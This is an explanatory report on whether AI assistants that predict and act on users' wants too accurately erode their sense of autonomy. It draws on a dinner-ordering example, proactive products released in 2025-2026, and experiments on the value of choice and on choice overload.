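# Whether anticipating users' wants too accurately undermines their sense of autonomy

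## What does it mean for an assistant to anticipate what someone wants?

An AI assistant is a program that carries out tasks for a person who asks in ordinary language. It answers questions, drafts messages, searches and, increasingly, books and buys things. For most of their history, such programs did nothing until the person typed or spoke. A proactive assistant also offers help or acts without being asked, so it must predict what the person wants before they say it. Anticipation is this prediction, whether or not the assistant acts on it. Pre-emption is acting on the prediction before the person has chosen.

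Mild forms of anticipation have been around for years. *Consumer Choice and Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (André, Carmon and colleagues, 2017) cites the recommendations on Netflix and Amazon and Google's Nest thermostat, which learns the temperatures its users prefer. The assistants on sale in late 2026 reach much further, into email, calendars and workplace chat, and they keep running while the user sleeps. The question is whether an assistant that guesses right nearly every time also takes away the user's feeling that their choices are their own.

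Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, complain that researchers and designers apply the word "proactive" to simple reminders and content recommendations as readily as to systems that anticipate a goal and act on it. These technologies leave the person very different amounts to decide, so a finding about reminders may not apply to software that spends money.

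### Autonomy, agency and control

Autonomy means governing one's own actions by reasons and values one endorses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes this from freedom, the ability to act without constraints, because autonomy concerns whether the desires behind an action are independent and authentic. A smoker who is trying to quit is free to light a cigarette, but he wishes he did not have the craving that moves him. André and colleagues use the same case to show that an algorithm can miss this wish, since software that learns from his past purchases will keep showing him cigarettes.

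The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* points out that everything people do responds to circumstances outside their control, but only some influences undermine their authority over their own actions. So an assistant's suggestion does not undermine autonomy merely because it changes what someone does.

*Don't Always Prefer My Chosen Objects*, a study of why people come to like what they have picked, defines the sense of autonomy as how far people feel free to make their own decisions and experience volition in their actions. Psychologists measure it by asking people about it. People can feel more or less free than they are. As André and colleagues note, people readily give consistent reasons for a choice when its real causes are hidden from them, so someone steered by a website may feel entirely free. Someone else may feel pushed around by a reminder that removed none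 of their options.

The sense of autonomy is easy to confuse with the sense of agency and with control. The sense of agency is the feeling of having caused an action and its result, as when someone presses a switch and the light comes on. Control is the ability to affect the outcome. *Autonomy in Consumer Choice* (Wertenbroch et al., 2020) distinguishes control from choosing freely. A gambler, for example, can bet on whatever number he likes but has no influence over where the ball lands. Conversely, a cook who must follow the restaurant's recipe has a great deal of control over the dish but did not choose it.

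Engineers also call software autonomous when it runs without supervision. *Consumer Autonomy in Generative AI Services* distinguishes this independence of the system from the user's perceived ability to make independent choices. One can increase while the other decreases, and this report is about the user's perceived ability.

### Friday dinner in five steps

Suppose a woman has ordered dinner through an app on each of the last 50 Fridays, and on 46 of them she ordered the same vegetable curry from the same restaurant. An assistant that can see her order history predicts curry for this Friday too, a guess that would have been right 92% of the time. Deciding what to do with that guess is a separate step, and the assistant has at least five options.

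| Step | What the assistant does | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Predicts silently | Works out that curry is likely and shows nothing | Everything: whether to order, from where, and what |
| 2. Ranks the options | Puts the curry at the top of the list | The whole choice, from a list whose order she did not set |
| 3. Suggests one | Sends a message at six proposing the usual curry | Whether to take up the idea, and placing the order |
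| 4. Asks for approval | Fills in the dish, address and payment, then waits | A yes or a no |
| 5. Places the order | Buys the curry | Eating it, or cancelling if there is still time |

The prediction is equally accurate in every row, but she isn't always aware of it. At the first step she can't tell that the assistant has made a prediction, and at the second she may not notice that the curry has moved up the list. From the third step on, she can see the prediction.

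Initiative, or whether the user asked for the help, also varies independently. The six o'clock message is unrequested help if the assistant sends it unprompted. But if she once told the assistant to propose a dinner every Friday, the same message is requested help, and she may feel quite differently about it.

Whether the assistant removes a choice is less clear-cut than the last row of the table suggests. Much depends on the default, the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. If the assistant asks for approval and she doesn't respond, no dinner comes, but if it places the order and gives her ten minutes to cancel, the curry comes unless she acts. She still controls the outcome because she can cancel and get something else, even though she didn't choose the curry. Only an order she can't cancel removes the choice entirely.

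An assistant with prior permission to act may still have to predict what the user wants. A user who says "order the curry every Friday unless I tell you otherwise" has made the choice herself, so the assistant doesn't need to predict anything. If she says "sort out my dinners", she has chosen to delegate but hasn't chosen the meals, so the assistant has to guess what she would want. Most real permissions are probably more like the second.

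A routine takeaway order may not involve any sense of autonomy to lose. André and colleagues observe that people make hundreds of decisions a day but would describe only a few of them as choices. They set out two accounts of which decisions produce a sense of autonomy. The first comes from self-determination theory, which treats autonomy as a basic psychological need. It holds that any freely motivated act with a visible effect can produce the feeling, as long as the person is aware of choosing and of not facing restrictions. The second holds that the feeling arises only when the person has to resolve an inner conflict, for instance between patience and impatience. If the second account is right, she loses almost no sense of autonomy when the assistant orders her usual curry, but she could lose more on a Friday when she is trying to give up takeaways. André and colleagues wrote that nobody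 had yet tested the two accounts against each other.

### What assistants do without a request in late 2026

ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI launched in September 2025, was an early mass-market attempt. It read a user's past chats overnight and delivered a set of short visual summaries in the morning. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Pulse*, gives the example of a gardener who once mentioned loving tomatoes and wakes to research on the best variety to grow. This is the third step, in which the software makes a suggestion and the gardener decides whether to follow it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* presented the product as a first move towards systems that would take helpful actions even when the user hadn't asked.

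OpenAI has since decided to retire Pulse in favour of scheduled tasks, where the user asks once for a daily briefing and ChatGPT picks the contents. The company says proactive features work best when they are personal, lead to action and let the user steer. With scheduled tasks, the user initiates the briefing, but ChatGPT still anticipates what they want in it.

OpenAI's more ambitious product is the dot, an "always-on" agent announced in *Introducing dots* on 29 September 2026. According to the *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the user gives a dot a goal, connects it to apps and defines what it can do on its own. The dot then keeps working between conversations on its own cloud computer. In the Japanese version of the announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), OpenAI adds that a dot learns its user's preferences and ways of thinking as they work together, and says the real appeal is finished work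 that arrives before the user thinks to ask for it.

A dot's unrequested actions fall at several different steps. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a dot that "looks for ways to help in the background" by reading the user's apps with tools that cannot change anything. When one early tester forgot to invoice a publication, his dot found the omission, prepared the invoice and sent it once he had approved, which matches the fourth step almost exactly. Inside OpenAI, dots start investigating a software bug without approval as soon as someone reports it on Slack, the workplace chat service. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that dots may suggest next steps or complete them, and that they ask for approval before sensitive actions.

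The decisions people delegate can be ordinary. When the journalist Casey Newton tried a dot, it declined a radio show's request because it clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer and answered a bookkeeper's questions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Turning down an invitation is a small act, but many people would want to do it themselves, or at least approve the refusal first.

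OpenAI has also added smaller features. Since late October, dots have been able to text some American subscribers updates that may be relevant to them. Codex, the company's coding tool, now predicts the user's next message and places it in the message box, according to OpenAI. Pressing Tab accepts the text, but the user must still send it. The predictions are on by default.

Other companies are selling much the same idea. CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* reports that Anthropic has opened a waiting list for Claude Duet, a research preview for paying subscribers. Duet works across a person's apps even when their devices are off and needs approval before certain actions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Claude Duet Requires Approval for Sensitive Actions* (2026). RTL's *ChatGPT Dots, Meta Muse, Claude Duet…* (2026) describes a race to take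 over everyday tasks and also names Grok Bot, from SpaceX's AI business. For both dots and Duet, much depends on which actions count as sensitive, because the assistant can take the others without asking. It is not obvious whether buying a fifteen-dollar curry should count as sensitive.

Meta's Muse, a free consumer assistant, seems to have the widest reach. Siegler (2026) wrote in *Profoundly Proactive* that it was still at the top of the App Store six weeks after its launch, although he thought most people had no idea what to do with such assistants. Downloads are therefore weak evidence of how it feels to live with one. According to Newsroom America, Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions. This would give Meta a commercial reason to prefer completed orders to suggestions, whatever the effect on users' sense of autonomy.

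### The accuracy claim and the pre-emption claim

André and colleagues gave an early and influential account of this worry, before any of these products existed. Technology that makes choosing easier should leave consumers better off, but they suggested it could backfire if people came to feel that they no longer controlled their own choices. People might then experience reactance, the motivation to restore a freedom that seems threatened or lost. The article is a self-described "speculative review" and reports no new experiment, so its claims are better read as hypotheses.

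They group several different causes together when they state the problem. They mention that algorithms are "getting better and better at anticipating consumers' preferences", that people often cannot understand how decision aids work, and that some devices could eliminate the consumer's input altogether, with results that may fit the person's preferences more closely than the person's own choice would have. The first cause is about accuracy, while the last is about who decides. A self-driving car, one of their main examples, involves both because it learns which route the passenger likes and also does the driving.

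The idea that anticipating users' wants undermines their sense of autonomy can mean two things. The accuracy claim is that better prediction itself harms the sense of autonomy, so the harm grows as accuracy rises. The pre-emption claim is that the harm comes when an assistant takes over a choice, however accurate its prediction was.

An improved assistant might have been right about dinner on 49 of the 50 Fridays instead of 46. If both versions only make suggestions, the accuracy claim implies that the user will feel less free with the improved one, even though she can ignore it just as easily. The pre-emption claim implies no such difference, but it does imply that she will feel less free when either version starts placing orders, even on the Fridays when it orders exactly the curry she wanted.

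An experiment on the accuracy claim would therefore hold the step fixed and vary how accurate the predictions are. It would have to ask people how free they felt separately from how satisfied they were. The older assistant gets four Fridays wrong and the improved one gets only one wrong, so satisfaction should rise with accuracy almost regardless of any change in autonomy, and a study that asked only about satisfaction could miss a real loss of autonomy. Participants would also need to be equally aware that a program was predicting what they wanted. An accurate prediction that stays hidden and changes nothing cannot alter how anyone feels, so the accuracy claim in its simplest form fails at the first step. If accuracy reduces people's sense of autonomy at any step, it must do so through what they notice or learn about the prediction.

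A test of the pre-emption claim would keep the assistant's predictions the same and vary what it does with them. It would compare people who got the right dinner after the assistant suggested it with people who got the same dinner because the assistant had already bought it. If the second group feels less free, bad guesses cannot explain the difference.

Data from real products will rarely settle this, because companies have good reason to start by automating the decisions they predict best. Accuracy and pre-emption then rise together, and a survey of unhappy users cannot show which one made them unhappy. Both claims could also be true, or accuracy could soften the effect of pre-emption, so that people mind a purchase made for them much less when it is the right one. André and colleagues suspected that the kind of choice matters too, and expected people to welcome algorithms that learn their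 preferences in most settings but resist them for choices that express who they are, such as whom to date or which church to join.

If the harm comes from acting before the user chooses, a company can predict as accurately as it can, provided it leaves the choice to the user. But if accurate prediction is itself harmful, leaving the choice to the user is not enough, and each improvement in the model's predictions makes the problem slightly worse.

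## Why do people value choosing for themselves?

Choosing has instrumental value when it gets people something they want, and intrinsic value when they would rather make the choice themselves even if the result is the same. If an assistant always guessed right, people could get the same results without choosing, but they would miss the experience of having chosen.

Freundt, Herz and Kopp, in *Choosing (not) to choose*, treat the value of choosing as the sum of an instrumental and an intrinsic part. The instrumental part is the value of the best option minus the average value of what somebody else would pick. Anything more that a person would pay to choose is intrinsic. Suppose the woman who orders a curry most Fridays values the dinner she wants at $20 and a wrong one at $10. An assistant that is right 92% of the time gets her a dinner worth $19.20 on average, so choosing for herself gains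 her 80 cents. With the improved assistant, which is right 98% of the time, she gains 20 cents, and with a perfect one she gains nothing. If she also values having chosen at $1, that value stays the same however accurate the assistant is.

On these numbers, she loses less by handing over the choice as the assistant becomes more accurate. If it buys dinner before she has chosen, she loses the dollar whether or not it buys the right one, as the pre-emption claim implies. The accuracy claim needs a further loss that grows as the guesses improve, and the calculation includes no such loss. She may also place no value on having chosen a Friday curry, in which case a good enough assistant saves her the trouble.

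### Choosing and endorsing

Self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan began developing in the 1970s, holds that people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy, competence (feeling effective at what one does) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). People who can meet these needs tend to be better motivated and feel better.

Autonomy here again means endorsing what one does. Its opposite is feeling controlled, whether by another person's threats or by one's own guilt. *Choice freedom* (Botti, Iyengar and McGill, 2022), a review of consumer research, gives a narrow version of the theory in which people feel autonomous only when they act out of interest rather than for a separate result. Deci and Ryan's own version is broader and distinguishes reasons that people feel are imposed on them from reasons they have made their own. So a diabetic who dislikes injections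 but takes them because she cares about her health is acting autonomously.

So people can be autonomous in this sense without doing everything themselves. A diner who asks the chef to choose for her, and is glad she asked, is acting autonomously even though she doesn't know what she will be served. Botti and colleagues cite a similar argument about control, that people can still feel that outcomes depend on their own actions after handing a decision to a benevolent proxy, provided they did so freely.

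The woman who tells her assistant to "sort out my dinners" therefore loses no autonomy when a curry she didn't pick arrives, as long as she still wants the arrangement. If the assistant started ordering without being asked, she might enjoy the curry and still object to the arrangement. Correctly guessing what she wants to eat doesn't show that she wants someone else to order it.

### What people will pay to decide

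Economists have tried to measure the value of choosing, which self-determination theory does not quantify, by seeing what people will give up for it. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, had people bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. They also asked participants to estimate the odds, to distinguish overconfidence from a preference for control. Given those estimates, people who cared only about money would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of decisions. The participants did so in 64.9%, and the average participant gave up 8 to 15% of expected earnings. Pride may explain some of this, since betting on the partner can mean admitting that the partner is more likely to know the answer.

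Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, used a less direct method. Participants could keep the right to pick a project and decide how much costly effort to put into it, or they could delegate that right to an agent. Each participant stated the minimum effort the agent would have to make for delegating to be worthwhile. At that minimum, keeping the right and delegating it were equally attractive to the participant, and each option amounted to a gamble with known odds.

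The experimenters then offered the same two gambles as ordinary lotteries, with no decision to keep or give up, and asked participants how much guaranteed money each was worth to them. On average, participants valued the gamble that had come with delegation about 17% more highly, so they had required a better gamble to give up the decision. A large majority placed some intrinsic value on keeping it. But as Freundt and colleagues point out, the decisions in the experiment affected more than one person. Part of the 17% may reflect a wish for power over someone else, or a dislike of being in someone else's power, and neither has much to do with personal choices such as what to eat for dinner.

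*The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) studied a situation closer to having an assistant, because the advisers were algorithms. The analysis covered 50 people, mostly young adults, who had to pick the better of two coloured shapes. In one half of the experiment a correct pick earned £10, and in the other half a wrong pick lost £10. Participants first practised alone, trying to work out which shapes won. No rule existed, and everyone was right half the time. They could then hand each decision to an adviser whose success rate and fee appeared on the screen. They owed the fee only if the adviser picked correctly.

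An adviser who is right 90% of the time and charges £1 would earn the participant £9 nine times out of ten, an average of £8.10, while guessing would earn an average of £5. Anyone who cared only about money would delegate. But the average participant was evenly split between delegating and choosing when the adviser was worth £8.15, so would have hired this adviser only about half the time. The average participant was in effect giving up a premium of £3.15 to make a guess. Participants slightly overestimated their own accuracy, at 57%, and adjusting for this reduced the premium to £2.50. When participants could lose money it was £3.53, and the difference between gains and losses was not statistically significant. If people mainly wanted to avoid regret, they should have been more willing to delegate the decisions that could cost them money.

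Participants actually lost less, about 70p per decision, because many of the advisers were poor value. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that people knew they were losing money, since their estimates of how well they had delegated were right on average. But each person's estimate was only loosely related to their performance, so many participants probably had only a rough idea of how much control was costing them. Some may have disliked paying fees or doubted the advertised success rates.

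Participants delegated to the adviser on about half the trials where it paid to do so and on only 5% of those where it didn't. A free adviser that was never wrong would have been worth £10, well above the average switching point. Greater accuracy made people more willing to give up the decision, so it seems unlikely that they object to accuracy itself. However, the advisers predicted which shape would win, not what the participant wanted. People might feel differently about software that has worked out their tastes.

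### Choosing when nothing depends on it

These experiments all have to estimate the instrumental value of choice and subtract it, so any error in that estimate also distorts the estimate of intrinsic value. Freundt and colleagues (June 2026) avoid most of this problem by making the instrumental value zero. They first find two options that a person likes equally, then ask how much she will pay to choose between them.

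Participants chose between two lotteries. Lottery A stayed the same throughout, with a 25% chance of 600 points and a 75% chance of 1,600, an average of 1,350. Lottery B paid either 600 points or a larger prize, at even odds, and the software changed the larger prize from one choice to the next. A participant who cared only about the average would pick A if the prize were 2,000 points, since B would average 1,300, and B if it were 2,200, since B would average 1,400. After ten such choices, the software would settle on a prize near 2,100, where both lotteries average 1,350 and she has no reason to prefer either. For someone who disliked risk, it would settle on a larger prize, because she would need more than 2,100 to find B as good as A.

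She then sees those two lotteries and can either pay a stated price to pick one herself or let another participant, who has nothing to gain or lose, pick for her. The price changes over ten rounds, and sometimes she is offered a bonus for choosing instead. If she would pay 60 points to choose but not 80, choosing is worth about 70 points to her, or roughly 5% of the average payout. A delegate who knew her tastes perfectly could not have done better or worse for her than she would herself, so anything she pays is for being the one who chooses.

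Among 1,422 people online, the average was 67 points, almost exactly this 5%, but the median was only 12. About 54% would pay to choose, giving up 14% of the expected payout on average. Another 27% would pay to have someone else choose, giving up 9% on average, and the remaining 19% put no value on choosing. The stakes were tiny, since 67 points were worth less than seven pence, but a laboratory version with higher stakes produced similar results.

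Freundt and colleagues checked whether people really liked the two lotteries equally. The 743 participants who ended up choosing for themselves split almost evenly between the two. The average was also much the same among people whose earlier choices had been highly consistent, which let the software locate their balance point precisely. The experiment can't show whether people like choosing or dislike the extra randomness of a stranger's pick.

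When a coin toss replaced the stranger, the average price fell by half but stayed above zero. Some of the premium seems to depend on who or what would decide instead, and people may mind a machine less than they mind another person. But a coin toss uses no information about the person, so this is weak evidence about an assistant that has read three years of someone's email.

Freundt and colleagues' 5% is far below the adjusted premium in the shapes experiment, which was about half the value of a guess. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the 5% estimate, the smallest, is probably the best guide to how much people value choosing for its own sake, because its design does the most to exclude other motives.

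None of these prices directly measures the sense of autonomy. Freundt and colleagues found no relation between their measure and standard questionnaires about how autonomous people feel or how much control they want. This is less surprising under Deci and Ryan's definition, because someone who pays to let a stranger choose may fully endorse that decision.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues speculate that people pay for choices that make no difference because valuing choice is a rule of thumb. People who choose for themselves usually get things that suit them better, so they come to enjoy choosing even where it brings no advantage. The researchers also suggest that choosing helps people learn, because someone who picked a good option knows how to get it again. If the rule of thumb is the main reason, people who grow up with others guessing their wants more accurately may value choice less, since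 the rule formed when such guesses were fairly bad, but they would still miss what they could have learned by choosing.

They also mention a dislike of ambiguity, since a person may feel less sure what will happen after delegating. That could explain some of the premium in their own experiment, but not the premium in Freundt and colleagues' experiment, where both possible picks were equally good.

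People may also value choices that do little for them afterwards. Botti and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants either chose an option or were given the same one. Choosing made them more satisfied only if they had enough information to tell the options apart. In another experiment, people who chose something for pleasure were more satisfied than people who had the same thing imposed on them, but this advantage disappeared when the choice was a practical one. This suggests that people lose less satisfaction when an assistant chooses their printer paper than when it chooses a novel for their holiday.

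Even an imagined choice can affect how people respond to objects. In *Don't Always Prefer My Chosen Objects*, researchers at Peking University asked students to imagine a shopping trip on which they had picked three small items, such as a mug and a pen, and a friend had picked three others. In a sorting task, the students were 129 milliseconds faster when their "own" items shared a key with pleasant words than when the friend's did. The effect was larger among students who generally felt that they chose their own actions. The difference may reflect a liking for anything associated with oneself as much as a liking for choice, and such a small difference in sorting speed is weak evidence about satisfaction with a purchase.

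### Does having a choice make people do better?

Teachers and employers tend to care more about whether having a choice makes people work harder than about what people would pay for it. Erika Patall, Harris Cooper and Jorgianne Robinson combined 41 studies of this question in a 2008 meta-analysis. Having a choice raised intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake, by about 0.3 standard deviations, so the average person with a choice was more motivated than roughly 62% of people without one. It also raised effort, performance and the feeling of competence.

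The effect was larger for children than for adults, and when the comparison group was under heavy control. It was also larger for choices irrelevant to the task, such as pen colour, than for choices between tasks. This fits the idea that people get something from choosing besides a better option, because having a preferred pen colour does little to make a puzzle easier.

Many of these studies used a yoked design, in which each person without a choice received whatever another participant had picked. Both groups therefore did the same tasks, but the people without a choice often got something they would not have picked. Part of their lower motivation could come from this poor match, which an accurate assistant would avoid. *Bias-Self-Management and the Role of Autonomy in Motivating*, a study of workers' contracts, tried to separate the effect of choosing from the effect of the match. It reports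 that autonomy raised productivity independently of any better fit between workers and their tasks.

The most famous evidence that choice is good for people comes from a 1976 study by Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin in a Connecticut nursing home. Residents of one floor heard a talk about their responsibility for their own lives, and could pick a plant to look after and choose which night to watch a film. On another floor, the talk stressed the staff's responsibility for residents, the staff looked after the plants, and the home set the film night. Three weeks later, nurses judged that 93% of the first group had improved overall, against 21% of the second. André and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that feeling in control can have far-reaching effects on health, stressing that the first group could act on their preferences rather than just state them.

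Langer and Rodin's nursing home experiment can't support a broad claim about choice. They assigned whole floors to the two treatments, not individual residents, so any other difference between the floors, such as a particularly cheerful nurse, could have produced the result. The treatment also combined a rousing talk with a plant and a film night, and nobody can tell which of them mattered. A follow-up after 18 months found that 7 of 47 residents had died in the group given more choice, against 13 of 44 in the other. The researchers first reported this difference as highly significant, then published a correction. A standard test on those numbers gives a probability of about one in eleven that chance alone would produce a gap so large. The experiment is a reason to take choice seriously where people have almost none, but it is very little evidence about people who already run their own lives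 and let software make a few decisions for them.

### When a mother chooses

Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published an experiment in 1999 that complicates this account. They gave word puzzles to about a hundred children aged seven to nine in San Francisco. Some of the children chose the type of puzzle and the colour of the marker. Others were told that the experimenter had chosen for them, and the rest were told that their mother had, though no mother had chosen anything. The children without a choice did the same puzzles that other children had picked, so the groups differed only in who they believed had decided.

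White American children solved more puzzles, and played with them longer in their free time, when they had chosen for themselves than when the experimenter or their mother had chosen. Children from Chinese and Japanese American families did best when they thought their mother had chosen, next best when they had chosen for themselves, and worst when the experimenter had chosen.

The Asian American children also did better with their own choice than with a stranger's, so they didn't simply care less about choosing. They differed in how they responded when their mothers chose for them. A mother knows what her child likes, and the children may have trusted her to pick well, but a second experiment suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. In that experiment, older children played a mathematics game set in space. Asian American children were most motivated when they believed their own classmates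 had voted on details such as the spaceship's name, although classmates have no special knowledge of which name a child would enjoy. Belonging to the group that chose seems to have mattered more than how well the choice matched the child's tastes.

Deci and Ryan's theory can explain this result. A child who wants to do what her mother wants has made her mother's choice her own, and going along with it also meets her need for relatedness. But the theory could then explain any result, if every good response to someone else's decision counts as endorsement after the fact. To test it properly, researchers have to ask people whether they endorse the arrangement, and measure separately how well they perform under it. Iyengar and Lepper mainly measured performance and persistence.

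An assistant doesn't obviously resemble either the mother or the experimenter. It may learn a user's tastes as well as a parent does, but the classmates' vote suggests that this knowledge wouldn't be enough to produce the same response as a mother's choice. The user would also have to feel that the assistant was on the user's side, which may be difficult if the company behind it takes a cut of what it buys.

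Culture also affects what people count as a choice. Botti and colleagues report that people in India are less likely than Americans to describe the same behaviour as a choice and more likely to see it as something they did. If so, an assistant could take over more small tasks in India before anyone felt that it had made a decision for them. Botti and colleagues also note that, across cultures, people who feel their decisions are more self-determined report better mental and physical health. People may differ in which decisions they want to make while sharing a dislike of feeling controlled.

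Recent surveys partly support this. *Freedom Counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2023) asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare sets of options and found that, across countries, most of them valued freedom of choice for its own sake. *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy* (Freundt and Herz) measured what people in nine countries would give up to choose for themselves when choosing could not improve the outcome. The preference was widespread, but its strength varied greatly between countries. Within each country, it was stronger among people who placed more value on self-reliance and personal identity.

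Freundt and Herz found that the differences between countries were related to power distance, a measure of how far people in a society accept that power is unequally shared. They found no link with individualism, although Iyengar and Lepper's results might lead one to expect the strongest preference in places where people see themselves as separate from their families and groups. Freundt and Herz call this evidence only suggestive, and with nine countries a single unusual one could create or hide a pattern.

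## Are people sometimes better off with less to choose?

About a quarter of the people in Freundt and colleagues' experiment paid to let a stranger choose between two lotteries for them, although both lotteries suited them equally well. Everyday choices usually take longer than that one and leave more room for regret. An assistant that predicts what people want could spare them much of that time and regret, which is probably the best argument for anticipating their wants.

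André and colleagues describe several ways choosing can leave people worse off. When no option is best in every respect, people have to give up one good thing to get another, and they may enjoy what they pick less than if they had simply been given it. People also imagine owning the options they are considering, so someone who has pictured her furniture in two flats may feel she has lost one when she signs for the other. Many choices take more time and worry than a slightly better result is worth. Sometimes having no choice is a relief, as when a diner enjoys the chocolate cake without guilt because the restaurant has run out of everything healthy.

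### Six jams or twenty-four

Choice overload occurs when having too many options leads people to make worse decisions, feel less satisfied or fail to choose. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) traces the idea to the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan and the puzzle of a donkey that cannot decide between two equally tempting piles of hay. Modern interest began with experiments that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000.

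Iyengar and Lepper set up a tasting table in an upscale Californian grocery, sometimes with 6 exotic jams and sometimes with 24. Everyone who stopped got a coupon for a dollar off. 60% of passing shoppers stopped at the larger display and 40% at the smaller one, but only 3% of those who stopped at the 24 jams bought one, compared with 30% of those who stopped at the 6. The larger display may have drawn in people who were merely curious, but this can't explain the whole difference, because about 12% of all the shoppers who walked past bought a jam when there were 6 and fewer than 2% did when there were 24.

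In another of the experiments, people chose from either 6 or 30 chocolates. Those with 30 enjoyed the process more but also found it harder and more frustrating. They rated the chocolate they picked at 5.5 out of 7, against 6.3 in the other group. Of those with 30, 12% accepted payment in chocolates instead of money, compared with 48% of those with 6.

### Why the average effect is close to zero

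Other researchers have struggled to repeat these results. Scheibehenne ran the jam experiment in an upscale German supermarket with 504 people and found no overload, and Greifeneder found none with exotic chocolates. Scheibehenne and colleagues then combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The small sets had 7 options on average and the large ones 34. The average effect of having more options was 0.02 standard deviations, and the plausible range ran from slightly harmful to slightly helpful. Overload was greater in published papers than in unpublished ones, and in older experiments than in newer ones.

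An average of zero can mean that the number of options never matters, or that having more options helps some people and harms others, so the effects cancel out. The results varied more than chance alone would explain, although much of this variation came from a dozen extreme comparisons. In a 2003 experiment, Alexander Chernev had people pick a chocolate from a set of 4 or 16, then measured how willing they were to swap it. With the larger set, people who had no ideal chocolate in mind were less attached to their pick, by 0.72 standard deviations, while those who had one were more attached, by 0.36. Across the meta-analysis, people with expertise or clear preferences also tended to benefit from having more options.

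Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, made these differences the main subject of a larger meta-analysis, with 99 observations and 7,202 participants. They found that overload is more likely under four conditions:

- people are unsure what they want
- the options are hard to compare
- the task itself is difficult, for instance because time is short
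- people want to spend as little effort as possible

Once they took these conditions into account, the overall effect was statistically significant.

The two meta-analyses conflict less than their headline results suggest. Scheibehenne and colleagues averaged the effect of larger choice sets across the experiments researchers happened to have run, so their result depends on how many used exotic jams and how many used familiar products. Chernev and colleagues estimated how the effect changes with circumstances. An average near zero is a good reason to doubt that long menus are generally bad for people, but it is weak evidence of how they affect a hurried person buying something unfamiliar.

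Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, offer a mathematical explanation for the conflict. They argue that satisfaction rises with the number of options and then falls, and that it peaks earlier for some people than for others. Suppose someone's satisfaction peaks at 15 options and falls evenly on both sides. An experiment comparing 6 options with 24 would find no difference, because both are nine away from the peak, even though 15 would be better than either. A newcomer whose peak is at 8 would be more satisfied with 6 options, and an expert whose peak is at 30 would be more satisfied with 24. According to Zhang and Xu's analysis and simulations, the conflicting results in the literature would be unlikely if more options were always better, or if the peak were always at the same number.

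The usual experiments may also be poor at detecting overload. Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, point out that researchers normally check whether people buy less from the larger set, when they should expect people to buy more from it. Suppose 12% of shoppers buy from a set of 6 jams and 88% don't like any of them enough to buy. If shoppers' liking for each jam is independent of their liking for the others, 0.88⁴, or about 60%, would buy nothing from a set four times as large, so 24 jams should sell to about 40%. If only 15% bought, the usual test would detect no overload, even though the shop had lost more than half of its expected buyers. Dean and colleagues admit that independence is a strong assumption, since someone who dislikes one gooseberry jam will probably dislike the next.

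One experiment compared many small sets of options with one large set. Each option was a sum of numbers written out in words, and participants could always take a default instead of working out the sums. If extra options can only help, people should take the default no more often from the full set of twelve than from any smaller set. Participants broke this rule, although the usual comparison of averages would have missed it, and there were signs of overload even in sets of three. The researchers designed the task to be likely to cause overload, so the result doesn't show that overload is common in shops, but it does make the earlier null results less reassuring.

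UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers* summarises the largest recent test, which took place on the shopping sites of the Chinese company Alibaba. When a shopper asked a seller about a product but didn't buy it within five minutes, an automated message recommended one to four products, starting with the one the shopper had asked about. Among more than 1.6 million people who saw the messages, two products led to more clicks and purchases than one, but adding a third or fourth reduced both. About two-thirds of the drop in purchases came from people who didn't start a new search. The drop was larger for expensive items and smaller for clothes.

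This is much better evidence than a tasting table, at least about recommendations. But the shoppers could still look at everything else on the site, and a purchase doesn't show that someone was pleased with it a week later. Like most research on overload, the experiment also didn't measure how free people felt.

### Narrowing the options and making the choice

If too many options make people worse off, an assistant has a good reason to show them fewer, but this alone isn't a reason to choose for them. Suppose the restaurants near the woman who orders curry on Fridays offer 200 dishes. If the assistant shows her three, she avoids nearly all the work of comparing and still picks her dinner. If it instead fills in one order and waits for a yes or no, she has nothing left to compare. Placing the order without asking would then save her only the trouble of answering, so overload can't justify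 it.

Narrowing the options also requires less accuracy than choosing for her. If the assistant orders for her on a night when she wants something new, it might pick the dish she would like best 30% of the time. If it shows her five dishes instead, that dish might be among them 75% of the time, and when it isn't, she can ask to see more.

A short list still takes part of the decision away from the user. An assistant that shows three dishes out of 200 has rejected 197, and the user may never find out what they were. One suggestion may also be too few. The Alibaba experiment gives some support for this, but its single product was one the shopper had just looked at and not bought, so the second product may have helped simply because it was new.

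Another weakness in the argument that overload justifies pre-emption is that overload is most likely when people don't know what they want, which is when an assistant has the least preference to predict. If a woman has ordered curry on 46 of the past 50 Fridays, an assistant can make an excellent guess about her next order, but a menu of 200 dishes is unlikely to overwhelm her because she can go straight to the curry. If she is choosing wine for her wedding and knows nothing about wine, she could use the help, but she may have no settled preference for the assistant to discover. Her choice might depend on which bottles happened to be at the top of the page. A good enough model might predict even that choice, but acting on the prediction would only give her the wine that the page order happened to favor.

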